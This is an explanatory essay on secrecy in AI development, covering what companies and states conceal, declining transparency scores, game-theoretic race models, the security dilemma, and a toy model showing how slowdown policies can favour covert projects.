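# Secrecy in AI development: who gains when work is hidden, and whether slowing AI drives it underground

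## What is kept secret, from whom, and why it matters

Secrecy in AI development means withholding information about AI systems, or the work that produces them, from competing companies, governments or the public. Companies do it to protect their investment in research, and states do it for much the same reasons that they keep weapons programmes secret. Secrecy matters more now that people inside the leading AI companies are asking for limits on how fast the technology advances, because nobody can enforce a limit on work they can't see.

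Suppose two companies are each perhaps two years away from a system that could do serious damage, and a government introduces a slowdown policy, meaning any rule or agreement that limits how fast AI capability may advance. One company complies. The other says it complies but continues in secret. If nobody finds out, the second company arrives first, and the policy has helped the developer that took it less seriously. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 survey of arguments about pausing AI, raises the objection that any pause with weak enforcement would disadvantage the companies that care most about safety, because they are the most likely to obey. AI companies share this worry. Fortune (2026) reported that they want government-backed rules that can verify a slowdown, since a company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

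But concealment could also help a careful developer, meaning one that would give up some speed or advantage to reduce the risk of disaster. If such a company is ahead and its rivals can't copy its methods, it has time for some months of testing. Whether the advantage goes to whoever conceals best or whoever takes most care depends a good deal on what the developer hides and from whom. To see why, it helps to know what goes into an AI system.

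### How compute, algorithms and staff produce capability

A current AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that computers gradually adjust as they process a large body of data. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs to this process, and adds the skilled people who put them together.

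Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips, often thousands of them in one data centre. It sets how many operations a developer can afford. Because chips differ, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, one unit being the compute of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Algorithms set how much capability each operation buys. A rough way to hold the two together is to multiply them:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

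A hypothetical developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents and methods three times as efficient as its rival's could train roughly what the rival could with 300,000. Multiplying chips by efficiency is a simplification, because some methods work well only at large scale, and a small project benefits less from them.

Staff both run the training and invent the algorithms. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers came up with it in 2017 using about as much data and compute as people already had, so the advance was the idea itself. Coming up with ideas takes little compute, but finding out which ones work takes more because researchers test them by running experiments, and a team with little compute can run fewer of these.

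Small teams are less of a threat because some algorithmic progress depends on scale, but people disagree about how much less. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, one participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale and called the matter an important crux. The participant didn't explain how they got the figure. If it is about right, a clever team with few chips falls steadily behind, but the team could be a serious competitor if the true share is, say, a third.

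Running a trained model takes chips, as training does, so a thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model.

These inputs differ in how easily an owner can keep them from others. Chips are physical objects that outsiders can detect and count, and an owner can deny other people access to them. Sastry and colleagues point out that algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, notes that researchers can often memorise advances in algorithms.

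### Five things to hide, three audiences to hide them from

A developer can keep at least five things secret: its model weights, its algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that get more capability from the same compute), how much compute it has and where, the capability it has reached, and its intention to build the system. It can hide each of these from rivals, governments or the public, and it rarely treats all three alike. A foreign state with its own AI programme is both a rival and a government.

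Weights are the most obvious thing to guard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that they are the end product of an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an adversary who stole them could erase what may be years of technological advantage. Weights that are secure against a competing company may still be within reach of a major intelligence service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites earlier work for the view that security against the most capable states could take many years to build.

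Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but they may still disclose fairly little about how they made the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30, below the mean for the whole group.

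An algorithmic method can be secret from the public even when every competitor knows it. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that most or all frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand the industry-level measurements that relate to the science of AI, except for particular cutting-edge breakthroughs. This is a judgement, and they offer no measurement to support it. If they are right, a fair part of today's secrecy keeps information from academics, journalists and legislators but hides little from competitors, although its commercial purpose is to keep competitors from learning it.

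Information about compute can be shared with a regulator but kept from everyone else. Sastry and colleagues discuss, among other policies, requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report how much compute they use for training. This would give the government a figure that rivals and the public never see. An official may also know where a data center is and how many chips it holds without knowing what the chips are doing.

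A company can most easily hide how capable its AI has become through internal deployment, which means using a system within the company before or without releasing it to the public. An Axios report of November 2026, relayed in TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, cites unnamed insiders as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both have systems far more advanced than the ones they offer the public. Outsiders also know little about the conditions under which companies use such systems. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows quoted in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), say that in many cases companies had not put internal safeguards in place. Fist and colleagues describe what the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill before the US Congress, would require developers to disclose. A developer would have to publish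 how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model internally, but would send its periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the Department of Commerce in confidence.

The big companies' intention to build AI smarter than people is the least secret thing about them. They announce it, and AI Futures Project believes them. A covert project is AI development hidden from the parties to an agreement or from the regulator entitled to know of it. If a state ran one in breach of a treaty, even the intention would be secret from its treaty partner, though the state's own officials would know of it.

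A policy can open some of the five and close others. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios (*First look*) that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Under the more detailed *AI 2040 transparency plan*, nobody outside the data centres gets the weights, nearly everybody gets the algorithms and experimental results, and the American and Chinese governments both see how the chips are being used. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, describes the sharing of algorithms and results more simply in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), writing that, to a first approximation, whatever any AI researcher can see, everyone can see. The *AI 2040* plan also describes an opposite arrangement, in which researchers and auditors stay inside a secure site and may not send information out, so that the algorithms remain secret too.

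### How publication shrank

AI developers are now far from that open, and less open than they were a few years ago. According to Fist and colleagues, OpenAI published detailed information in 2020 on the architecture, training recipe and data of its language model GPT-3. In 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's capability to its training compute, data and architecture. A competitor could use them to work out how large a model to train on a given budget.

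Frontier companies now mostly leave out such details. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute are among the topics on which companies disclose least. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Stanford CRFM's site for the project, shows that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for basic information about the model itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. That omission also deprives outsiders of electricity figures, which they could use to estimate compute.

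The average score on the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 18-point fall is not a reliable measure of how much disclosure declined, because the researchers rewrote their indicators for 2025 and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Much of the 2024 rise also came from a new procedure in which companies filled in reports for the index. Companies that stopped disclosing something they had previously disclosed provide clearer evidence. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers in 2025, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) but not in 2025. Among the six companies present in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-to-last in 2025. Changes to the indicators explain a shift in rank less easily than a shift in the average.

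IBM scored 95, so a large company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list. It also sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies disclose much more than others. The leading laboratories rank in the middle. The researchers suspect that these firms want to avoid a conspicuously low rank and have no reason to aim for a high one.

In one recent move toward openness, OpenAI released partial figures on 22 November 2026 about its progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a large general body of data. The figures appeared in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for common limits across the industry. This account comes from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), which reproduces a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,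 saying that the company hopes the field will agree to such limits.

### Three claims about secrecy

People who argue over whether all this withholding is good or bad tend to run three claims together:

- Secrecy delays dangerous progress for everyone.
- Secrecy favours whoever keeps it longest.
- Secrecy favours careful developers.

The claim that secrecy delays progress rests on the fact that researchers build on one another's published results. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts a well-known precedent in which physicists reportedly led by Leo Szilard withheld results that would have sped up work on the atomic bomb, before the Manhattan Project brought in state secrecy. A commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040* wanted something similar for machine learning, arguing that Google had given the transformer away and that the success of OpenAI and Anthropic depended on it.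 The commenter conceded that if Washington keeps knowledge from foreign powers, those powers have a reason to invest more in their own research. Others in the thread added that restrictions would probably make the public worse at judging the risks, and that if only the American and Chinese governments had a very efficient method, each could run it without the other knowing.

The claim that secrecy favours whoever keeps it longest is about advantage over competitors. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* says that better algorithms are the main thing protecting an AI company from its competitors, and that this protection disappears once everyone has them. The plan presents this as an argument for openness, because a company has little reason to race for a method that it must share at once.

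The claim about careful developers holds only if they are also good at keeping secrets, or at least use the time well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A careful company that works in secret will therefore find it hard to distinguish itself from a careless one making the same claims.

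Any of the three can hold without the others. Suppose a front-runner will reach some dangerous capability in two years, and a follower who reads its papers will get there six months later. If the front-runner stops publishing, the follower will get there eighteen months later instead. The lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the capability the front-runner has now, triples. The front-runner benefits from its secrecy, but the dangerous capability still first appears in two years.

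Suppose instead that the front-runner had also been relying on the follower's papers, and that both stop publishing. Each might be delayed by a year, which would leave the gap between them unchanged and give neither an advantage.

We can't tell from the numbers in either case which company is careful. Being careful is different from guarding secrets, and can make it harder. A careful company may keep its work secret because it fears theft, but it may also bring in outside testers and talk to its regulator, so more people know about the work. A careless company with an eighteen-month lead doesn't have to spend any of it on testing. Nor might a careful company need to keep a secret for long. If it found a serious fault during three months of secrecy, those months could be worth more to it than the years for which a rival hides its methods.

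## How rivals behave when they can or cannot see each other

Secrecy also changes how competitors behave. A company with a six-month lead will use that time for testing only if it believes it has the lead, and its rivals decide how much to hurry based partly on what they believe about the company. Researchers study such situations with race models, simple mathematical games in which each competitor makes its best choice given what the others are likely to do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built one for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* and were surprised to find that competitors who know more about each other may run a more dangerous race.

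### A race in which precautions cost speed

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

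In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams so hostile that they would prefer the disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, matters because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. One point rarely changes who wins if capabilities run from 0 to 10, but if they run from 0 to 0.5, a mediocre team can win by being reckless.

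The model has three versions. Teams know every team's capability in one, only their own in another, and nobody's, not even their own, in the third. The solution to each version is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices such that no team would gain by changing its own choice alone.

When everybody's capability is public, all that matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The best team wins, and its safety level is

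s = Δ / e if Δ is smaller than e, and s = 1 otherwise.

If two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and its expected payoff would also be just under 0.3. If it stays behind, it gets half the value of a success that has a 60% chance of happening, which is 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. But if the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the runner-up could win with almost 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4. That is more than the 0.35 it would get by staying behind, so the leader can't go above 0.6 without being overtaken.

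Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not the other's, and that capabilities can be as high as 2. With two teams, the formula for a team of capability x becomes s = x / (1 + e). The leader chooses 1.4 / 1.5, or about 0.93, and still wins. The chance of disaster falls from 40% to 7%. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

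This pair of teams is unusually close, though. Had the runner-up's capability been 0.8, the gap would have exceeded the enmity, and a leader who could see it would have taken full precautions. To compare the three versions fairly, we need the average over all the capabilities that the two teams might have. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the two teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | µ = 2, e = 0.5 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
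|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / 2e | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | x / (1 + e) | 19% | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | Δ / e | 23% | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know only their own capability cut corners when they are weak. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely when µ is large. Teams that can see each other's capability cut corners when the top two are close, however strong they both are, which happens more often than every team being weak.

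The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* says that danger increases the more the teams know about each other, which is a stronger claim than the results support. In the last column of the table, where enmity is moderate and recklessness gives a team a large advantage, teams that can see each other are safer than teams that know only their own capability. The body of the paper acknowledges this. It suggests encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping information secret otherwise, but adds that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

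Total ignorance is always the safest of the three. The 2013 paper described AI research as close to it, since organisations knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI was. That is much less true today, because scaling laws give developers a fair idea of how much capability they can get from their chips, and this knowledge is unlikely to be lost. The relevant comparison is now between teams that know only about themselves and teams that also know about their rivals.

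### When it helps to see a rival

In the model above, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. In their model of two states, the chance that state 1 wins is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two scores (capability minus safety, as before), e is here the mathematical constant 2.718 and not enmity, and m is what they call decisiveness. When m is low, luck plays a large part. At m = 1, a state with a lead of 0.3 has a 57% chance of winning. At m = 6 the same lead gives 86%, and at m = 20 it gives nearly 100%. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

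More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. Decisiveness also determines whether information about the rival helps or harms. If states see that they are far apart in capability, the weaker one has little reason to gamble and the stronger one can be careful. If they see that they are close, both drop precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm outweighs the benefit only in highly decisive races. In their main simulation, with capabilities up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the race is safer when states can see each other as long as decisiveness (m) is below about 6.

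Lower decisiveness helps close rivals the most. Two states that know they are evenly matched will still take care if sacrificing a little safety barely changes their odds of winning. Weak states that can't see the other side respond much less to falling decisiveness, and they can't find out that their gamble is hopeless.

Openness about capabilities suits the early stage of a technology, when nobody knows what will work, while secrecy is better in the final stage. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the change with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the American government to forecast how long the work would take. It then put far more money into the bomb and gave less weight to precautions.

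It is hard to place AI on this scale because nobody has measured m for AI or for anything else. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Language models fit that description fairly well, since each generation is largely a bigger and better-trained version of the last. But their 2023 paper also warned against hype about language models, because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That reason has weakened since. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), many people now expect AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade. If that forecast is right, the case for showing rivals everything is weaker than it was in 2023, at least under this model.

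Whether a wide gap reduces risk also depends on how hostile the rivals are to each other. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, the laggard holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, but only if the competitors are moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which a wider gap reduces risk between mild rivals but increases it between bitter ones. They mention North Korea as a weak state that was hostile enough to develop nuclear weapons anyway.

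One extension of the model fits AI better than the basic version, in which only the winner's precautions matter. In the extension, the loser also runs dangerous tests along the way. Both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and suffers from the other's carelessness. An AI company in third place also trains and uses powerful systems, so its secrets matter for safety as well as for its chances of winning.

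### Leaders who share discoveries so that laggards stop

Both of these models treat information as something competitors happen to have or lack, but a leader can also share it on purpose. In the preliminary working paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader could share discoveries with a laggard in return for the laggard giving up the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and get this help in return.

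The model is a race of no fixed length between two states. In each period, both decide whether to do AI research. Research sometimes produces a discovery that brings immediate benefits and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. One discovery would permanently transform the contest, but neither state knows how far away it is. The state that reaches it first gains in every later period, and the other loses.

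Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps its most advanced work to itself and never shares the final breakthrough. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and both race. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing the research itself. The leader is sure of reaching the final breakthrough first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

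Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. Paying the laggard to stop would seem simpler, but the laggard won't agree because it can foresee the payments ending. As the leader pulls away, the laggard's threat to start racing again becomes empty, and the leader has no more reason to pay.

If AI research brings only small immediate benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up. If both the immediate benefits and the final prize are larger, according to *The IAEA Solution*, the rivals can avoid a race only when the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In one numerical example, a bargain to avoid the race works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a gap of three or more, the leader is confident enough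 of winning that it would rather share nothing.

In the basic version of the model, both states know exactly how large the gap between them is and whether the other is researching. Stafford and Trager say that extensions allow for imperfect monitoring, and that a little cheating could help by making the deal more attractive to a laggard that would otherwise refuse it. They argue that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others would notice. The laggard's side of the bargain is harder to accept, because it gives up the transforming discovery for good and must then live with a rival that has it. A state that expects the winner to dominate it completely may not think a stream of older technology is enough in return.

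### The security dilemma

A state can be drawn into a race even if it has no wish to win a prize, because the steps it takes to be safer make other states less safe, and they respond. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. In his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether other states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence.

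If attack is easier than defence and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, even peaceful states must arm heavily and expect the worst of each other. If defence is easier and states can tell the weapons apart, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. States that can't tell them apart may still be secure if defence is strong enough. Where attack is easier but states can tell the weapons apart, they may get some warning of an aggressor, because a peaceful state could buy defensive weapons instead.

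Rendall and colleagues argue that the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could set off an intense security dilemma between the United States and China. Some analysts they cite think AI will favour attackers, for example by helping them design biological weapons or find the submarines that carry an opponent's nuclear missiles. Others disagree, including the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to get round them. Nobody can settle this yet, but fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis even if the fear is unjustified.

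Telling peaceful AI from threatening AI is also difficult. Rendall and colleagues point out that outsiders can't count AI as they can count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its capability are imprecise. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable. They think a project to build superintelligence would be different, because it would need the largest data centres and would stand apart from ordinary commercial AI. They note that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

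Even if they are right, that answers only part of Jervis's question. A foreign government may be able to tell that a project aims at superintelligence but not whether its owner wants it for protection or dominance. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

People also disagree about what kind of game the two states are playing, which determines how much it helps them to see each other. Those who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view and rejects it. In its example, each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state would race even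 if it could see for certain that its rival had stopped.

Katzke and Futerman propose a trust dilemma instead, a game they take from Jervis's article. In their version, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state wants to hold back if it trusts the other enough to do the same, and with these payoffs a chance of just over 11% is enough. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be at least 50%. So rivals in a trust dilemma can stop a race by showing each other enough to create that trust, without showing everything.

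Which game applies depends on how good it is to win alone. Katzke and Futerman think it would be bad, because a race could bring war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country. But their example shows how easily a state could still decide to race. Suppose the US thinks that if it builds a superintelligent system, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares most about its own survival would go ahead. If it could see enough of China's work to lower its 20% estimate to 5%, it would hold back. The American decision here depends on an estimate that secrecy makes uncertain. Another problem is whether either state would cheat after agreeing to hold back.

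### Why a secret crash programme could invite an attack

Some American writers have proposed a national programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a programme could start a war. Their argument adopts its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

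On those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival that falls behind has to expect its deterrent to stop working soon. If it waits until the system is finished, it will be too late to resist. A limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres and chip factories might seem less dangerous than doing nothing, though the attacker would be gambling that the US would not answer with a full nuclear strike.

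Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the programme could avoid provoking such an attack:

- The rival has not grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the main reason for the programme disappears.
- The US manages to mislead the rival about how far it has got. They consider this unlikely, since the rival could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
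- The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

If rivals can steal an AI programme's work, as the Soviet Union stole from the Manhattan Project, they keep pace and the programme gains little. Better security can make theft harder, but rivals who can't steal the work may use force instead. Tight security could also mean concentrating the programme in a few places, which makes a single attack more effective.

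A rival won't attack a project it doesn't know exists. The danger of attack comes when a project is big enough to notice but too secret to inspect, so the rival knows roughly what is going on but has to guess how close the project is to completion.

Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that an attack would follow. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attacker might not be able to destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they don't dismiss the risk, because the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly.

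Concealment worked fairly well for South Africa's nuclear programme. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the programme assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to the country, but the programme didn't set off an attack or a race. South Africa was a small power that put secrecy ahead of speed, though, and its six bombs didn't threaten to make American or Soviet deterrence useless. An American crash programme would differ on each of these points.

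The race models leave out the possibility that a laggard will attack the leader, since a laggard in them can only work faster or slower. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the safest thing that rivals can discover is that one of them is far ahead, because the laggard sees that it can't win and leaves the leader to take its time. In *The Manhattan Trap*, the same discovery might lead the laggard to attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention preventive attack as a separate danger of technology races but set it aside to concentrate on accidents. So even where these models favour openness, showing a bitter rival that it is hopelessly behind could reduce the risk of accidents but increase the risk of war.

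### Two races against misjudged rivals

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases. In two of them, states raced against a rival much weaker than they thought, though neither case fits perfectly.

During the Second World War, the United States did not know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but the worry lasted until after the first test. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the government put development ahead of safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the American effort, said in *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would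 fail.

This supports the view that hiding capabilities can be dangerous. If the Americans had been able to see the German programme, they would have had less reason to hurry, but they might not have slowed down. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then, fear of Germany could no longer explain the haste. The project had acquired other reasons to continue, which a race model with two competitors and one prize leaves out.

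In the late 1950s the United States overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in October 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958 and quickly built more. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40.

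Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a race made worse by private information. In their account, the Americans took risks because they believed they were behind, and credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is harder to reconcile with what followed. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, even though it had known for most of the buildup that it was far ahead. The model predicts that states will compete less under those conditions.

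One problem with the missile gap as evidence is that it was a contest over numbers. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish such contests from races for a new technology, and their model covers only the races. A state building its five-hundredth missile doesn't trade speed against the risk of a technical disaster in the way a state testing its first bomb does. The missile gap is therefore better evidence of how governments respond to a hidden rival than of how safely they then behave.

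Khrushchev's empty boast spurred the Americans on, and so did the first Soviet satellite, Sputnik, which was launched in the same month of 1957 and which everybody could see. President Eisenhower had not been treating the American satellite programme as urgent, but he made it a priority after the launch, and the first American satellite followed four months later. As the models predict, clear information about a close rival started the race.

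### A leader that cannot see its rivals does not know it leads

The German and Soviet cases suggest an objection to the idea that secrecy makes races safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, strong teams that can't see their rivals are careful because they know they are strong. But a real company or government can't tell from measuring its own systems whether it is a year ahead or a year behind. It may cut corners that a leader has no need to cut, because it can't rule out that it is losing.

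The disputed assumption is that the teams, though they don't know each other's capabilities, all know the range those capabilities come from and how likely each value is. This tells a team quite a lot about a rival it can't see. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 2 and every value is equally likely, a team with a capability of 1.4 can work out that it has a 70% chance of being ahead of a single rival.

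We can test the effect of changing that belief with Emery-Xu and colleagues' general formula for the safety level of a team that knows only its own capability. Suppose the team now believes strong rivals are much more common than the original model assumes, so that the chance of a rival falling below capability c is (c/2)¹⁰ instead of c/2. With its capability still at 1.4 and enmity still at 0.5, the team thinks it has about a 3% chance of being ahead. If the better score always wins, its safety level falls from 0.93 to 0.23. If its belief is mistaken and the actual rival is at 1.1, the team is ahead but cuts safety as if it were far behind.

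A leader can also underestimate its rivals, as Eisenhower did with Soviet progress before Sputnik. It then takes more care than its lead allows, and at worst loses the race. But there are reasons to expect overestimates. A defence planner who underestimates a threat may be blamed for a catastrophe, while overestimating it only wastes money. Rendall and colleagues also point to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

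Rendall and colleagues think something like this may be happening with AI. Many Americans believe China is racing them to superintelligence, but the paper finds this far from clear, since China doesn't obviously talk or behave that way in public. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story comes almost entirely from American actors, many of them in the technology industry. It adds that neither country yet shows the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear race. However, a well-hidden Chinese programme would look much the same from outside as no programme at all. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may start racing in earnest if it comes to believe the American account.

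The objection doesn't show that leaders should publish everything, because it concerns what the leader can see, while the danger in a close, decisive race comes largely from what the runner-up can see. All three versions of the original model give every team the same kind of information, but with real intelligence services, a leader might know a good deal about its rivals while they know little about it. The leader could then be confident enough to take precautions without revealing to the runner-up how close the race is. None of these models covers that case. The leader would also need to trust its own intelligence, and intelligence can be wrong, as it was in 1957 when the US Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet missiles.

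## Why limits on speed reward concealment

The race models leave out the disadvantages of working in secret. A hidden project can't buy chips freely, advertise for staff or sell what it makes, so it will normally fall behind a competitor that does the same work openly. Few developers therefore have a reason to hide their work while open work is legal. A slowdown policy reduces the disadvantage of hiding, because it slows open projects while hidden ones continue as fast as they can.

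### A slow project and a stopped frontier

A small model shows how large this effect could be. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how fast a hidden project would go or how often inspectors would find one. Let a year of normal progress be the distance that the front-runner covers in a year with no restrictions. If open development moves at speed f, and a hidden project moves at speed h and starts G years behind, then after t years

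gap = G + (f − h) × t

Suppose a hidden project runs at 0.3 of normal speed and starts one year behind open development. With no restrictions, open development runs at normal speed, so the gap grows by 0.7 years each year and the hidden project never catches up. If all open development stops, the hidden project closes the gap in about 3.3 years (1 / 0.3).

The project also has to stay hidden for that long. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it each year, its chance of staying hidden for t years is 0.8ᵗ, or about 48% for 3.3 years.

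| Speed of open development | Time for the hidden project to close a one-year gap | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no limit) | Never | – |
| 0.3 | Never | – |
| 0.2 | 10 years | 11% |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 33% |
| 0 (full stop) | 3.3 years | 48% |

So a limit helps the hidden project catch up only if it cuts open development to less than 0.3 of its unrestricted speed. Even if the whole industry slowed by half, which would be drastic, the hidden project would fall further behind every year. Anyone who worries mainly about cheats should therefore prefer slow progress to a halt. But if the next advance is dangerous, slow progress still leads to it, and a halt may be worthwhile even though it gives a cheat a better chance of catching up.

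A hidden project that catches up with the frontier may still not have reached a dangerous system. If that system is one year of normal progress beyond today's frontier, unrestricted developers would reach it in a year. Under a full stop, the hidden project has two years of normal progress to cover, which takes it 6.7 years, and it has a 23% chance of staying hidden throughout. In this model, even a badly enforced stop delays the danger by more than five years, but if the system is built, it will belong to a developer that broke the rules.

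The results depend heavily on the detection rate. At 10% a year, the project has a 70% chance of going undetected for the 3.3 years, and at 40% it has an 18% chance. A constant rate is a simplification, because a growing project has more people who could expose it. The hidden project might also slow down, since it can no longer borrow from open research once that has stopped.

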